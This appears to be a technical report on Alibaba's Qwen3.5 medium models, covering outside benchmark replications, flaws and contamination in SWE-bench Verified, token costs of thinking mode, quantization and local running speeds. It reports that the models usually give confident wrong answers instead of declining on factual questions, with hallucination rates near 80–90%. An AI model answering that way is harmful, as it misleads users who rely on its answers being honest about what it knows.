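The 27B and GPT-5-mini have almost identical scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI stopped recommending the day before Alibaba released the medium models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for this decision.

Many of the tests reject correct work. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a model that fixes the bug correctly but picks another name fails.

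The second reason is that models have seen some of the answers. The problems come from public software projects, whose code AI developers commonly use for training. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about particular tasks, each reproduced details of the original fix or problem description for some of them. A model that remembers the fix can supply the unmentioned function name and pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail.

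OpenAI did not test the Qwen3.5 models, GPT-5-mini or Sonnet 4.5 in this way, so its results don't show which of them benefited most. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, several times Sonnet's lead of 4.8 points over the 27B. That lead could therefore reflect better recall of public code as well as better programming. Sonnet also led on Terminal-Bench 2 and OSWorld-Verified, which use different tasks and so are more useful evidence that it was stronger at practical work.

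OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement with longer and more realistic tasks. It later reported that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Alibaba's launch tables don't include SWE-Bench Pro scores for the medium models, but Alibaba Cloud reported a score of 50.9 for the Qwen3.5 flagship in April, after correcting some of the benchmark's faulty tasks itself.

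## What outside testers measured

Tests by other organisations mostly agree with Alibaba's scores, and they put the 27B and the 122B-A10B about level with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They disagree about Alibaba's boldest claim, that the 35B-A3B beats Qwen3-235B-A22B. One index puts the 35B-A3B well ahead, and another puts the two level. The tests also found that the models usually make up an answer when they don't know one and write a great deal of text to reach their scores. Alibaba's tables leave out both weaknesses.

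### The Intelligence Index at launch

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs on every model it covers. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets the same prompts and settings, and generally only its first answer counts. The benchmarks use mainly English text, so the index reflects little of the medium models' strength in Chinese or with images.

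Version 4.0 was in use when the medium models came out. VentureBeat reported that it had dropped three benchmarks that AI companies often quote in their marketing. Two of the three, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, are in Alibaba's tables. New tests took their place, and version 4.0 combined ten in all:

| Area | Tests in version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Jobs with tools | GDPval-AA (office work such as presentations and analyses), Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service for a telephone company) |
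| Programming | SciCode (code for scientific research) |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt (physics problems) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), AA-LCR (long documents), IFBench (following instructions) |

Most of the scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026). The GPT-5-mini score comes from Design for Online's *OpenAI: GPT-5 Mini*, which reproduces Artificial Analysis' data. The Qwen, Claude and Gemma models ran with thinking on. Gemma 4 is a family of open models that Google DeepMind released in April 2026.

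| Model | Index, version 4.0 | Output tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 45 | 86 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 25 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 98 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 42 | 91 million |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 42 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 39 million |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37 | 100 million |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 31 | 73 million |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | 30 | 63 million |

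The 27B, the 122B-A10B, GPT-5-mini and Sonnet 4.5 are within two points of each other, too close to rank with confidence. The 35B-A3B is four points below GPT-5-mini and six below Sonnet. In Alibaba's own tables, the 35B-A3B was also the weakest of the three Qwen models against GPT-5-mini.

The index supports Alibaba's claim about the older Qwen model. The 35B-A3B leads Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 by seven points, or by eight if the older model's score is the 29 that Artificial Analysis gave it in February. The 35B-A3B also led the other open models with 3 or 4 billion active parameters by at least six points.

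The tie between the 27B and the 122B-A10B is more surprising, because the 122B-A10B has four and a half times as many parameters. The dense 27B uses 27 billion parameters for each token, while the 122B-A10B uses 10 billion, and on this mix of tests that seems to make up for the 27B's smaller total.

### How closely outsiders reproduced Alibaba's scores

Artificial Analysis ran several of the benchmarks that Alibaba reported. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* and its page on the 122B-A10B reproduce the individual results as of 10 April 2026.

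| Test | Model | Alibaba | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 35B-A3B | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27B | 85.5 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond | 122B-A10B | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| IFBench | 35B-A3B | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| AA-LCR | 35B-A3B | 58.5 | 62.7 |
| AA-LCR | 122B-A10B | 66.9 | 66.7 |
| MMMU-Pro | 27B | 75.0 | 75 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35B-A3B | 22.4 | 19.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 122B-A10B | 25.3 | 23.4 |

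The differences are small and go in both directions, so they give no sign that Alibaba inflated its scores. Humanity's Last Exam is the only test where the outside score was lower for both models that have scores from Alibaba and outside testers. On AA-LCR, the outside score for the 35B-A3B is four points higher than Alibaba's. Alibaba's own score put the model slightly behind Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored 60.0, so that gap may have been due to chance.

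The largest discrepancy is in fixing software. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its competing 120-billion-parameter model, gives the 122B-A10B a score of 66.4 on SWE-bench, while Alibaba reports 72.0. NVIDIA used a program called OpenHands to connect the models to the software projects. It measured only 41.9 for gpt-oss-120b with this set-up, compared with 62.0 in Alibaba's table, so OpenHands probably explains much of the gap for Qwen too. The Qwen model still outscored NVIDIA's own model, which got 60.5 in NVIDIA's test.

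NVIDIA's report gives the 122B-A10B the same scores as Alibaba does on Humanity's Last Exam (25.3) and the February 2025 HMMT mathematics problems (91.4). NVIDIA may have copied these figures, so they may not be separate evidence.

NVIDIA also reported that its model produced up to 7.5 times as much text per graphics card as the 122B-A10B, but it ran its own model with 4-bit numbers and Qwen's with 16-bit ones. With both at 16 bits, NVIDIA's model produced only about twice as much. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar trade-off in its own test on NVIDIA's B200 cards. The 122B-A10B scored six points higher on the index than Nemotron 3 Super but produced 40% less text per card.

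### Why the same models later have lower scores

Current scores for the 35B-A3B are much lower than 37 because the index has become harder. The model has not changed.

Artificial Analysis (2026) made the first large change to its index in June. It replaced the telephone company in the customer service test with a bank, switched to newer command-line tasks and let models work for longer on the office tasks. It also dropped IFBench, where the 35B-A3B had one of its highest scores, because the test no longer distinguished between the best models. After these changes, tasks that use tools made up half of the index.

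In August, version 4.1.1 improved the grading, which raised scores slightly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Harder tests were added again in September, including GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents and gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion. The best model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2% on it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 then added office tasks that span several business programs and another new set of command-line tasks.

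| Version | Date | 35B-A3B | 27B | 122B-A10B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Until June 2026 | 37 | 42 | 42 | – |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | 30 | – | 33 | 63 |
| 4.3 to 4.3.2 | From September 2026 | 19 (estimate) | 23 (estimate) | – | 51 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3 shows Claude Opus 5's score falling from 63 to 51, although the model had not gotten worse. The figures of 19 and 23 come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) vs. Qwen3.5 27B (Reasoning)*, which marks them as estimates because the company had not run every new test on these models.

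Scores from the same version can still be compared. In version 4.1.1, the 35B-A3B scored 30, the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's 4.5 generation, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* lists the 122B-A10B at 33, which is three points above the 35B-A3B and 19 below Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

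### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

The medium models do worst on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so a model that declined to answer every question would score 0. Artificial Analysis's comparison page lists −48 for the 35B-A3B and −44 for the 27B.

The scores also cap the share of questions each model could have answered correctly. The 35B-A3B's score of −48 would mean 26% right and 74% wrong if it answered every question, and less than 26% right if it declined any. The 27B got at most 28% right.

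A second measure, the hallucination rate, is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't get a question right. Artificial Analysis reported that Qwen3-235B-A22B got 22% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 90%. It therefore answered about 70% of all questions wrongly (90% of the remaining 78%), and 22 minus 70 gives its score of −48.

The 35B-A3B therefore scores about the same as the older model, though the two results date from different months and the test may have shifted a little in between. (The 27B had −42 in April and −44 later.)

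Artificial Analysis attributes the poor results mainly to size, since a small model has less room for facts. In April it gave the 27B −42, the 397B-A17B flagship −30 and GPT-5 at medium effort −10. Size is a good explanation for how much a model knows, but not for how often it guesses. Qwen's flagship had a hallucination rate of 88% in February. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports rates of 80% for the much smaller 4B and 82% for the 9B. If small size caused guessing, the flagship should have had the lowest rate. Qwen's training is a likelier cause, perhaps because it rewarded correct answers without penalising wrong ones, but Qwen has not published enough to check.

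When the 35B-A3B or the 27B gives a confident answer about an obscure fact, the answer is more likely to be wrong than right unless the model has a document or a search result to work from. This is probably the most important finding in the outside tests for anyone running either model at home.

### The cost of thinking

The 27B generated 98 million tokens to complete the index, nearly four times as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored one point higher. Artificial Analysis lists 69 million for GPT-5.1 at high effort and 57 million for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both much stronger models. The 35B-A3B generated 100 million, compared with a median of 23 million for open models of about its size.

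Gemma 4 31B, the competitor closest in size to the 27B, scored three points lower and used 39 million tokens. The 27B used more than twice as much computation, measured as tokens times active parameters.

Turning thinking mode off saves most of these tokens. Without it, the 27B used 25 million tokens and scored 37, five points lower. The other two models lost about six points each, but the losses varied widely from test to test. The scores without thinking come from Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)* and its counterpart for the 122B-A10B.

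| Test | 35B-A3B, thinking | 35B-A3B, no thinking | 122B-A10B, thinking | 122B-A10B, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, version 4.0 | 37.1 | 30.7 | 41.6 | 35.9 |
| IFBench | 72.5 | 44.5 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 26.5 | 10.6 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| AA-LCR | 62.7 | 55.3 | 66.7 | 56.0 |
| SciCode | 37.7 | 29.3 | 42.0 | 35.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7 | 12.8 | 23.4 | 14.8 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 89.2 | 86.3 | 93.6 | 84.5 |
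| GPQA Diamond | 84.5 | 81.9 | 85.7 | 82.7 |

Instruction following declines most without thinking. The 27B's IFBench score falls from 76 to 46.9, the figure in Design for Online's *Qwen: Qwen3.5-27B*. IFBench was among the text tests where Alibaba reported the largest gains over the older Qwen3-235B-A22B, which it scored at 51.7. All three medium models score below 51.7 without thinking, so the improvement depends on the written reasoning.

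Turning thinking off lowers GPQA Diamond scores by only two or three points, but on Humanity's Last Exam the 35B-A3B loses about seven points and the 122B-A10B about nine. On command-line tasks, the 122B-A10B's score hardly changes, while the 35B-A3B's falls by more than half, so it is better to leave thinking on when using the smaller model as an agent.

Artificial Analysis found that the 35B-A3B, running on Alibaba's servers, took 15.6 seconds to begin its answer with thinking and 3.6 seconds without.

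The 27B without thinking and the 35B-A3B with thinking both score 37. The 35B-A3B writes four times as many tokens but does a ninth of the arithmetic per token, so it does less than half as much arithmetic in total.

### Epoch AI puts the old and new models level

Epoch AI has its own overall measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Benchmark Explorer, the index combines about 40 benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from school testing. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can place models on one scale even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks.

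Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives the hosted version of the 35B-A3B a score of 144. Its *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Jul 2025)* gives 143 to the July 2025 Thinking version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, the one in Alibaba's comparison. The one-point difference is well within the margin of error. In Epoch AI's data on the leading models, OpenAI's o1 scores about 143 with a 90% range of 141 to 144, and the range for a Gemini model near 145 is wider. The best models' scores have been rising by 14 points a year, so one point is less than a month of progress.

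The two Qwen models reach their nearly equal scores in different ways:

| Test | Qwen3.5-Flash | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 20% | 40% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 84% | 87% |
| LMCA (conceptual reasoning) | 29.1 | 29.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82% | 80% |
| DTBench (conceptual reasoning) | 83% | 80% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 20% | 9% |
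| Vending-Bench 2 (running a simulated business) | $463 | −$11 |

On SimpleQA Verified, the older model answered twice as many questions correctly. The gap was much smaller on SimpleVQA, the picture quiz in Alibaba's tables, where the older vision model led by only three points. The SimpleQA Verified result strongly supports the idea that the larger model's extra parameters hold facts.

The newer model did better on the unfamiliar puzzles, which fits its gains in reasoning. On Vending-Bench 2, the best model made $16,843 and Qwen's own flagship finished with $1 according to Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*. The newer model's win at the low end of that range is probably mostly luck.

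The mathematics problems are useful because they were written for a practice contest, so they are less likely than famous competition problems to appear in training data. They date from 2024 and 2025, though, so Qwen3.5 could still have been trained on some of them. The older model scores three points higher on these problems, while in Alibaba's table the newer one is four points ahead on the February 2025 HMMT problems and almost level on the November set. Overall, the two seem about equally good at competition mathematics.

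Epoch's result is compatible with the seven-point lead on the Intelligence Index because the two measures test different skills. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index included instruction following and three tests of tasks that involve using tools, the areas where the Qwen3.5 generation improved most. Artificial Analysis reported in February that the flagship scored 28 points higher than Qwen3-235B-A22B on IFBench and 27 points higher on Terminal-Bench Hard. Of the seven Epoch tests with scores for both models, none mainly tests instruction following and only Vending-Bench involves a long task.

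The 35B-A3B is better than the older model at using tools and following instructions, but probably not in general ability, and it knows fewer facts. Matching the older model would still be a considerable achievement with about a seventh of the parameters.

### Programming, users' votes and other languages

The 35B-A3B's programming looks weaker in outside tests. Qwen3.5-Flash scores 266 on ALE-Bench, a test made up of contest problems in which programs compete to find the best solution. An open model that Google DeepMind released in April 2026 has the same overall score from Epoch AI as Qwen3.5-Flash, 144, but scores 926 on ALE-Bench. The best model scores 3,036.

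Users also prefer the Google model to Flash for programming questions. On Text Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Flash is rated 1238 for programming and the Google model 1364. On a chess-style scale, that gap means users would prefer the Google model's answer about two times in three. Voters reward clear presentation as well as correct code, so their votes are weaker evidence of ability than tests that run the program.

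The 35B-A3B may also be slightly worse at scientific programming than Qwen3-235B-A22B, the older model it was meant to surpass. Epoch AI lists a SciCode score of 41% for the older model, and Artificial Analysis measured 37.7% for the 35B-A3B. The scores may come from somewhat different set-ups, but Alibaba itself also reported higher scores for the older model on most programming tests.

Alibaba's results in other languages are harder to check, partly because the benchmarks contain errors. AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined 14 Arabic datasets to build QIMMA, a benchmark of more than 52,000 questions. Two language models, one of them Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, scored every question against ten criteria. Native speakers then reviewed any question that either model scored below seven or on which the two clearly disagreed.

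The reviewers found questions with wrong answers marked as correct, garbled text, and references to missing tables. AlQadi and colleagues discarded 436 (about 3%) of the 14,163 school exam questions in ArabicMMLU. If the multilingual tests in Alibaba's tables have a similar share of faulty questions, some of the narrow results are doubtful, such as the 35B-A3B's 1.8-point lead over Qwen3-235B-A22B on MMMLU and its one-point deficit against GPT-5-mini.

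## Running the 27B, 35B-A3B and 122B-A10B on one's own machines

The 35B-A3B is the most practical of the three open models for most home computers. At 4 bits it fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card or a 32-gigabyte Mac, and it generates text several times as fast as the 27B. The 27B needs a little less memory and is somewhat more accurate, but it is slow without a fast graphics card. The 122B-A10B needs at least 70 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any consumer card has. It suits machines whose processor and graphics chip share a large pool of memory.

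These choices all assume compressed weights. Good 4-bit versions seem to lose about 1% of the original's accuracy on average, so Alibaba's phrase "near-lossless" is roughly fair for the weights. Results vary at 3 bits, and the phrase is not fair at 2 bits.

### How quantization works

The simplest method divides the weights into small blocks. In each block it takes the largest weight, ignoring the sign, and divides it by 7 to get the block's scale. It then divides every weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. The results run from −7 to 7, so each fits in 4 bits. When the model runs, the software multiplies each stored number by the scale to get back an approximate weight.

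In this block of eight weights the largest is −0.70, so the scale is 0.10:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.21 | −0.70 | 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.56 | −0.38 | 0.09 |
| Divided by the scale | 2.1 | −7.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | −1.2 | 5.6 | −3.8 | 0.9 |
| Stored number | 2 | −7 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| Restored weight | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

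Rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale, or 0.05. One unusually large weight would increase this error. If the −0.70 were −2.80, the scale would be 0.40, and the weights 0.21, 0.33 and 0.56 would all be rounded to 0.40. Small blocks limit the problem to the few weights that share a scale. A typical block has 32 4-bit weights and a 16-bit scale, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight.

Better methods run sample text through the model to find the weights that affect its output most, and round those more carefully. GPTQ, the method Alibaba used for its 4-bit releases, rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those not yet rounded to offset each error. Mixpeek's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-GPTQ-Int4* lists Alibaba's GPTQ version of the 122B-A10B, and a user on NVIDIA's forum names the 27B version in the thread *Best Q4 / NVFP4 model for quality Qwen3.5-27B or alternatives?*

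### Download sizes

Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, lists the memory each model needs in *Qwen3.5 - How to Run Locally*. The figures are close to the download sizes, and processing a long text takes more memory than listed.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 54 GB | 30 GB | 17 GB | 14 GB |
| 35B-A3B | 70 GB | 38 GB | 22 GB | 17 GB |
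| 122B-A10B | 245 GB | 132 GB | 70 GB | 60 GB |

Actual files differ by a few gigabytes. The Hugging Face user apolo13x reports cutting the 27B from 51.8 to 18.4 GB in *Qwen3.5 27B NVFP4*, and *Qwen3.5 35B A3B NVFP4* reports cutting the 35B-A3B from 67.0 to 21.8 GB. The 122B-A10B shrank from about 234 to 75.6 GB in *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B NVFP4 Quantized for DGX Spark*. The files end up at about a third of their original size, not a quarter, because they contain the quantization scales and keep some sensitive layers at higher precision.

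Some of these publishers probably count a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes, which makes a file look about 7% smaller. 67.0 of those units equal 72 ordinary gigabytes, the size Unsloth gives for the 16-bit 35B-A3B.

### What limits writing speed

With a single user, the time it takes to read the active parameters from memory usually limits the speed. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

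**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

At 4.5 bits, each parameter takes 0.5625 bytes, so generating each token with the 27B requires reading 27 billion × 0.5625 bytes, or 15.2 GB. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a fast consumer card, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, has 128 GB of shared memory but a bandwidth of only 273 GB per second.

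| | 27B | 35B-A3B | 122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read per token | 15.2 GB | 1.7 GB | 5.6 GB |
| Ceiling on an RTX 5090 | 118 tokens/s | 1,062 tokens/s | Does not fit |
| Ceiling on a DGX Spark | 18 tokens/s | 162 tokens/s | 49 tokens/s |

All of the 35B-A3B's experts take up memory, but the machine reads only the active ones for each token, so the model's theoretical limit on generation speed is nine times the 27B's on any machine that can hold both.

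On the Spark, the 122B-A10B can run 2.7 times as fast as the 27B despite being 4.5 times its size. Large mixture-of-experts models suit machines with shared memory, which have plenty of memory capacity but relatively little bandwidth.

### Measured speeds

The table lists the speeds that users measured beside the ceilings for the same hardware. The Mac results come from oMLX's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-5bit* and its M5 Max and M5 pages. The RTX 5090 result comes from *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026). A user in *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on single Spark* measured the speed on a GX10, a computer similar to the Spark. The figure for the Spark itself comes from *Qwen/Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*.

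| Model | Hardware | Software | Measured, tokens/s | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B-A3B | Mac, M5, 32 GB | oMLX | 62 | 91 | 68% |
| 35B-A3B | GX10, 128 GB | llama.cpp | 72 | 162 | 44% |
| 35B-A3B | Mac, M5 Max, 128 GB | oMLX | 135 | 364 | 37% |
| 35B-A3B, 5 bits | Mac, M3 Ultra, 256 GB | oMLX | 88 | 397 | 22% |
| 35B-A3B | RTX 5090, 32 GB | llama.cpp | 214 | 1,062 | 20% |
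| 122B-A10B | DGX Spark, 128 GB | llama.cpp | 24 | 49 | 49% |

The Mac tests used a context of about 1,000 tokens. The ceilings assume 4.5 bits per weight, or 5.5 for the M3 Ultra. The actual bit width may differ where the user did not report it.

The 35B-A3B runs closer to its ceiling on machines with slower memory. On the RTX 5090, reading 1.7 GB takes about one millisecond, but the model takes almost five to generate each token. The remaining time probably goes to arithmetic, choosing experts and starting many small calculations in each layer. The ceiling is also somewhat too high, because many 4-bit files keep the layers that every token uses at 8 bits or more. Extra bandwidth will therefore speed up this model less than the rule predicts.

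For the same reason, compressing a model further may hardly speed it up. *Qwen3.5 122B A10B APEX GGUF*, by mudler, reports that the 122B-A10B generated 85.5 tokens per second at 8 bits and 91.8 at 4 bits on a machine with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. The 4-bit file was 40% smaller, but the model ran only 7% faster.

There is less data on the 27B. A user in the thread about the 122B-A10B expected the 27B to run at no more than 15 or 16 tokens per second on a Spark, which is consistent with the ceiling of 18.

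Speculative decoding can exceed the ceiling because it can produce several tokens each time the weights are read. In albond's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on single Spark*, a set of patches that includes this technique raised the speed from 28.3 to as much as 51 tokens per second. The GX10's owner adapted the method to the 35B-A3B and got 119 to 130. Another user reported in *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B optimizations on single Spark* that a different form of speculative decoding reached 92 to 101 tokens per second on web code but slowed short chats from at least 60 to about 44.

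Long texts also slow the models, because the full-attention layers have to read a growing KV cache. On the M3 Ultra, the 35B-A3B's speed fell from 88 tokens per second with 1,000 tokens of context to 49 with 64,000. Processing the prompt adds a separate delay, which depends mostly on how fast the machine does arithmetic, because it can process many prompt tokens each time it reads the weights. The ordinary M5 took 8.3 seconds to start answering a 4,096-token prompt.

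### How far the compressed versions drift

The cheapest way to check a compressed model is to compare its predictions with the original's. Both models read the same text, and at each point they give a probability to every possible next token. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the compressed model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two models' predictions are identical. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, while the compressed model gives them 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. The divergence is then 0.085 − 0.045 − 0.026 = 0.014.

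That is almost exactly the average for the 4-bit version of the 35B-A3B in Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026). (GGUF is the file format llama.cpp uses.) Only one token in a thousand exceeds the level in the last column.

| Unsloth's file | Size | Average divergence | Exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_K_XL | 36.0 GB | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Q6_K_XL | 28.2 GB | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| Q5_K_XL | 23.2 GB | 0.007 | 0.24 |
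| Q4_K_XL | 19.2 GB | 0.014 | 0.41 |
| Q3_K_XL | 16.1 GB | 0.031 | 0.95 |
| Q2_K_XL | 12.0 GB | 0.097 | 2.91 |

The number after the Q is the approximate number of bits per weight. Drift about doubles from 5 bits to 4 and again from 4 to 3, then triples from 3 to 2. The rare large errors matter because a single wrong token in a long chain of reasoning can make the later steps wrong too.

Files with the same nominal precision also differ. In Unsloth's comparison, 4-bit files from various publishers range from an average of 0.010 to 0.027, and much of the difference depends on which layers the publisher compresses. Unsloth tested 121 combinations and found that most expert weights can be compressed to 3 bits with fairly little harm, while the attention layers and the output of the Gated DeltaNet layers are very sensitive to compression. The sensitive layers are a small part of the model, so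 keeping everything except the experts at 8 bits instead of 4 adds only about 1.5 GB.

Unsloth learned some of this after releasing poor files. Its first 2-, 3- and 4-bit "XL" versions stored some layers in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that uses 4.25 bits per weight. MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, so a block cannot have a scale such as 0.10. Unsloth found that the format did much worse than ordinary 4-bit storage on several attention and Gated DeltaNet components. It removed the MXFP4 layers on 27 February, three days after the models came out, according to release notes reposted by the Hugging Face user arvvvvvv.

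On 5 March, Unsloth replaced the files again and told users to download them again. The new 4-bit file for the 35B-A3B was 7.8% larger, but its largest divergence on any token fell from 5.9 to 2.9.

KL divergence is only a rough guide to quality. Most publishers measure it on short passages of Wikipedia, so a file tuned on similar text looks better than one tuned on conversations and programming. Unsloth cites a compressed version of MiniMax-M2.5 that had worse divergence than another but scored better on programming and knowledge tests. The better-scoring version was Unsloth's own, so Unsloth has an interest in the comparison.

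### Task scores after compression

Scores on real tasks are better evidence. Marie (2026) collected them for several sizes, including the 27B and the 35B-A3B, in *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method*. He gave each version between 750 and 998 problems in programming, science, general knowledge and mathematics, with up to 32,000 tokens for each answer, and measured how much the number of errors grew. A rise from 10 errors in 100 to 15, for example, is a 50% increase in errors, although accuracy falls by only five points.

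Marie concluded that 4 bits is "very safe" overall, that 3 bits is not always good enough, and that users should avoid 2 bits for all the sizes he tested except the 397B flagship. He did not test the 122B-A10B. The losses appeared in general knowledge and harder reasoning, but even 2-bit versions kept their scores on the easiest mathematics test, which may be why users often fail to notice the damage. Marie treats changes of up to about 10% in the number of errors as noise.

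4-bit compression also did little harm in other tests. With thinking on, apolo13x's 4-bit versions kept 99.1% of the 27B's average accuracy and 98.8% of the 35B-A3B's. For the 122B-A10B, mudler compared 8-bit and 4-bit files on four tests of 400 questions each. The 4-bit file scored 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 points lower on three of them and 0.1 higher on the fourth. These differences are too small to mean much, but the tests were short ones of common sense and knowledge, where compression tends to do the least harm.

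A larger loss appears in *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which compressed an older and much smaller Qwen model with 4 billion parameters:

| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 79.6% | 62.9% | 72.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 63.2% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 62.2% | 55.4% | 59.8% |

This version reduced both the weights and the activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, to 4 bits, whereas most GGUF files compress only the weights. A small model also has less redundancy to absorb the errors. The result does not contradict Marie's, but it shows why "4-bit" alone is a poor guide to quality. On programming, most of the loss came from medium and hard problems.

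The hardest practical test is also the least conclusive. Schwartz (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3*, ran the 35B-A3B on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified:

| Version | Bugs fixed | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, llama.cpp | 36.2% | 275 |
| 8 bits, llama.cpp | 40.4% | 11 |
| 5 bits, llama.cpp | 38.8% | 8 |
| Original weights, vLLM | 46.0% | 145 |

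Compression cannot have made the model better at programming. The 16-bit version ran out of time on more than half the bugs, and Schwartz suspected he had run too many agents in parallel. He did not test a 4-bit version. All four scores are far below Alibaba's 69.2%, and part of that gap may come from OpenHands, the agent program he used.

Users' impressions of 4-bit versions of the 122B-A10B also differ. In *Qwen/Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, one user found a 4-bit integer version noticeably worse in their own work, while another found no difference between an 8-bit version and one in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format. People with demanding work would do well to try an 8-bit version on a few of their own tasks before choosing a 4-bit one.

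Compression may also make the models reason at greater length, which would offset some of the speed it gains. In *Qwen3.5 27B Latency and Throughput*, Marie (2026) describes compressed Qwen3.5 models as very close to the originals on most benchmarks, but he titled a companion study "Similar Accuracy, More Thinking".

### Moving experts to main memory

A mixture-of-experts model can run well even when it does not fit entirely in the graphics card's memory. The software keeps the layers that every token needs on the card and puts some of the experts in the computer's main memory.

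Moving some of a mixture-of-experts model's experts to main memory slows it much less than moving part of a dense model. Main memory in a typical recent desktop delivers about 90 GB per second. If 5 GB of the 27B is in main memory, the computer has to read all of it for every token, which takes 56 milliseconds and limits the speed to 18 tokens per second. If 5 GB of the 35B-A3B's experts are there, an average token needs only 8 of every 256, or 0.16 GB, which takes less than 2 milliseconds to read.

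AI-Radar's *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE* describes a user who ran the 35B-A3B on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 GB of video memory. The model file takes about 18 GB, so part of it must have been in main memory. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the model wrote 44 tokens per second. It read a prompt of nearly that length at 1,154 tokens per second, so reading the whole prompt took about a minute and a half.

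If a model is too large for the graphics card's memory and main memory combined, llama.cpp can read the rest from disk, but much more slowly.

### Tool calls and long thinking

Many early users had trouble with tool calls. To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format, which the software around it must recognise and carry out. A chat template sets how the software lays out messages, tools and replies as a single text for the model. Unsloth found a fault in Qwen3.5's template that affected every publisher's files, and released a corrected template that works with any of them.

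Other faults were in the programs that run the models. One Spark owner's tool-call errors disappeared after an update to llama.cpp. Another owner, in *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on single Spark*, found no single fix that worked fully with both of the coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode, and described the problem as 90% solved.

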